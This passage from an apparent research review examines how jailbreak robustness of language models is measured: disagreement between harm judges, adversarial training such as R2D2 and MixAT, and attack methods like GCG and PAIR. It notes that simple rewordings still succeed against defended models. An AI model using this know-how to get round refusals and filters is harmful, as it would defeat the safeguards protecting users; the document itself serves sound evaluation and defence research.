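Deciding whether an image classifier is wrong takes one comparison with the label. Deciding whether a reply is harmful usually takes another language model as judge. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the same attacks with two judges:

| Model and attack | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 8.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 19.7% | 59.6% |
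| Llama 2 7B with R2D2, PAIR | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 7B with embedding attacks, PAIR | 3.0% | 17.7% |

They conclude that the methods compare similarly under both judges. That is broadly true, but in the last two rows a twofold advantage under one judge disappears under the other. Even the stricter judge may count too many attacks as successful. After reading replies by hand, they estimate that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were false.

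Such false alarms can push measured robustness below true robustness, so measured robustness is not an upper bound, as it is for images. The error grows when each request is scored by the worst result across several attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model facing seven attacks would appear to fail on 30% of requests.

Missed harm has the opposite effect, and both kinds of error shrink the measured difference between models. Suppose two models actually fail on 10% and 30% of requests, and the judge mislabels 20% of failures and 20% of safe responses. The measured failure rates are then 26% and 38%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If the judge's error rates differ between models, the measured ranking can reverse.

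*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that, under the conditions of robustness tests, they were on average no better than chance. The study did not cover adversarially trained models, whose unusual replies might be even harder to judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its instructions and the model behind it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the simple text-matching measures of earlier work, the length of the reply being scored could change the success rate by up to 30%.

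### No agreed limit and no AutoAttack

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that the field risks repeating the history of broken image defences under harder conditions. Text attacks have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on image perturbations. Any prompt is allowed, so two papers can test very different threats under the same name. Limits on embedding perturbations can't replace it, because they apply to training and vary between models. Hu and colleagues don't limit the perturbation size at all and restrict only the number of attack steps.

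Automated attacks on text are also weak, even against undefended models. In *MixAT*, GCG succeeded on only 47.5% of requests to an undefended Llama 3 8B, while the combined tests reached 90%. A low success rate for one attack may therefore be poor evidence of a model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues report that people still outperform automated attacks.

The check with an unlimited perturbation is also harder to apply to language models. Xhonneux and colleagues applied it to embeddings, and the attack succeeded on all their models, which is evidence against masked gradients there. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value implies only four data points. For text, Schwinn and colleagues note that even unlimited attacks often fail without much manual work, so a failed attack doesn't show that the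 test is faulty.

They propose narrower problems with clear answers. One is to extract a key from a model trained to withhold it unless given a secret input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists and can recognise success without a judge. They also want public leaderboards, open models and standard code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox that Hu and colleagues used, supplies some of the code. HarmBench fixed a set of 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attacks on 33 models. Unlike AutoAttack, neither has become an accepted minimum test. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outside re-tests than for images, because attacking large models takes so much computing power and labour.

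They concede that simplified problems could draw research away from real threats. People found some of the most effective rewordings by hand rather than with automated attacks, and a benchmark about hidden keys would not have revealed them.

### Do these methods still raise the attacker's cost?

A defence that some attack can beat may still be worth having. In the *MixAT* results for Zephyr, the seven tests succeeded an average of 90% of the time against the undefended model and about 21% against R2D2. An attacker who picks one method at random will usually fail against R2D2, and one who wants to succeed reliably has to try several. Each attempt takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. This is why Schwinn and colleagues include the attacker's effort in their definition of a threat model.

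The benefit also adds to that of other safeguards. A filter can inspect the meaning of text, and Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for classifiers that screen requests and replies. An attacker then needs a single prompt that gets past both the filter and the model's own refusals.

However, an attacker needs only the easiest attack that works, and GCG is one of those that take the most effort. R2D2 makes GCG nearly useless, but an attacker can switch to another attack. If simple rewordings still succeed against adversarially trained models, as Hu and colleagues report, the training adds almost no effort for an attacker making those requests. The case for MixAT and for Hu's method is better, because both train on varied wording as well as on perturbed embeddings. Measuring the benefit would require plotting success against the attacker's total effort, with the attacker free to choose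 any attack. Mazeika and colleagues plotted success against the number of steps, and only for GCG.
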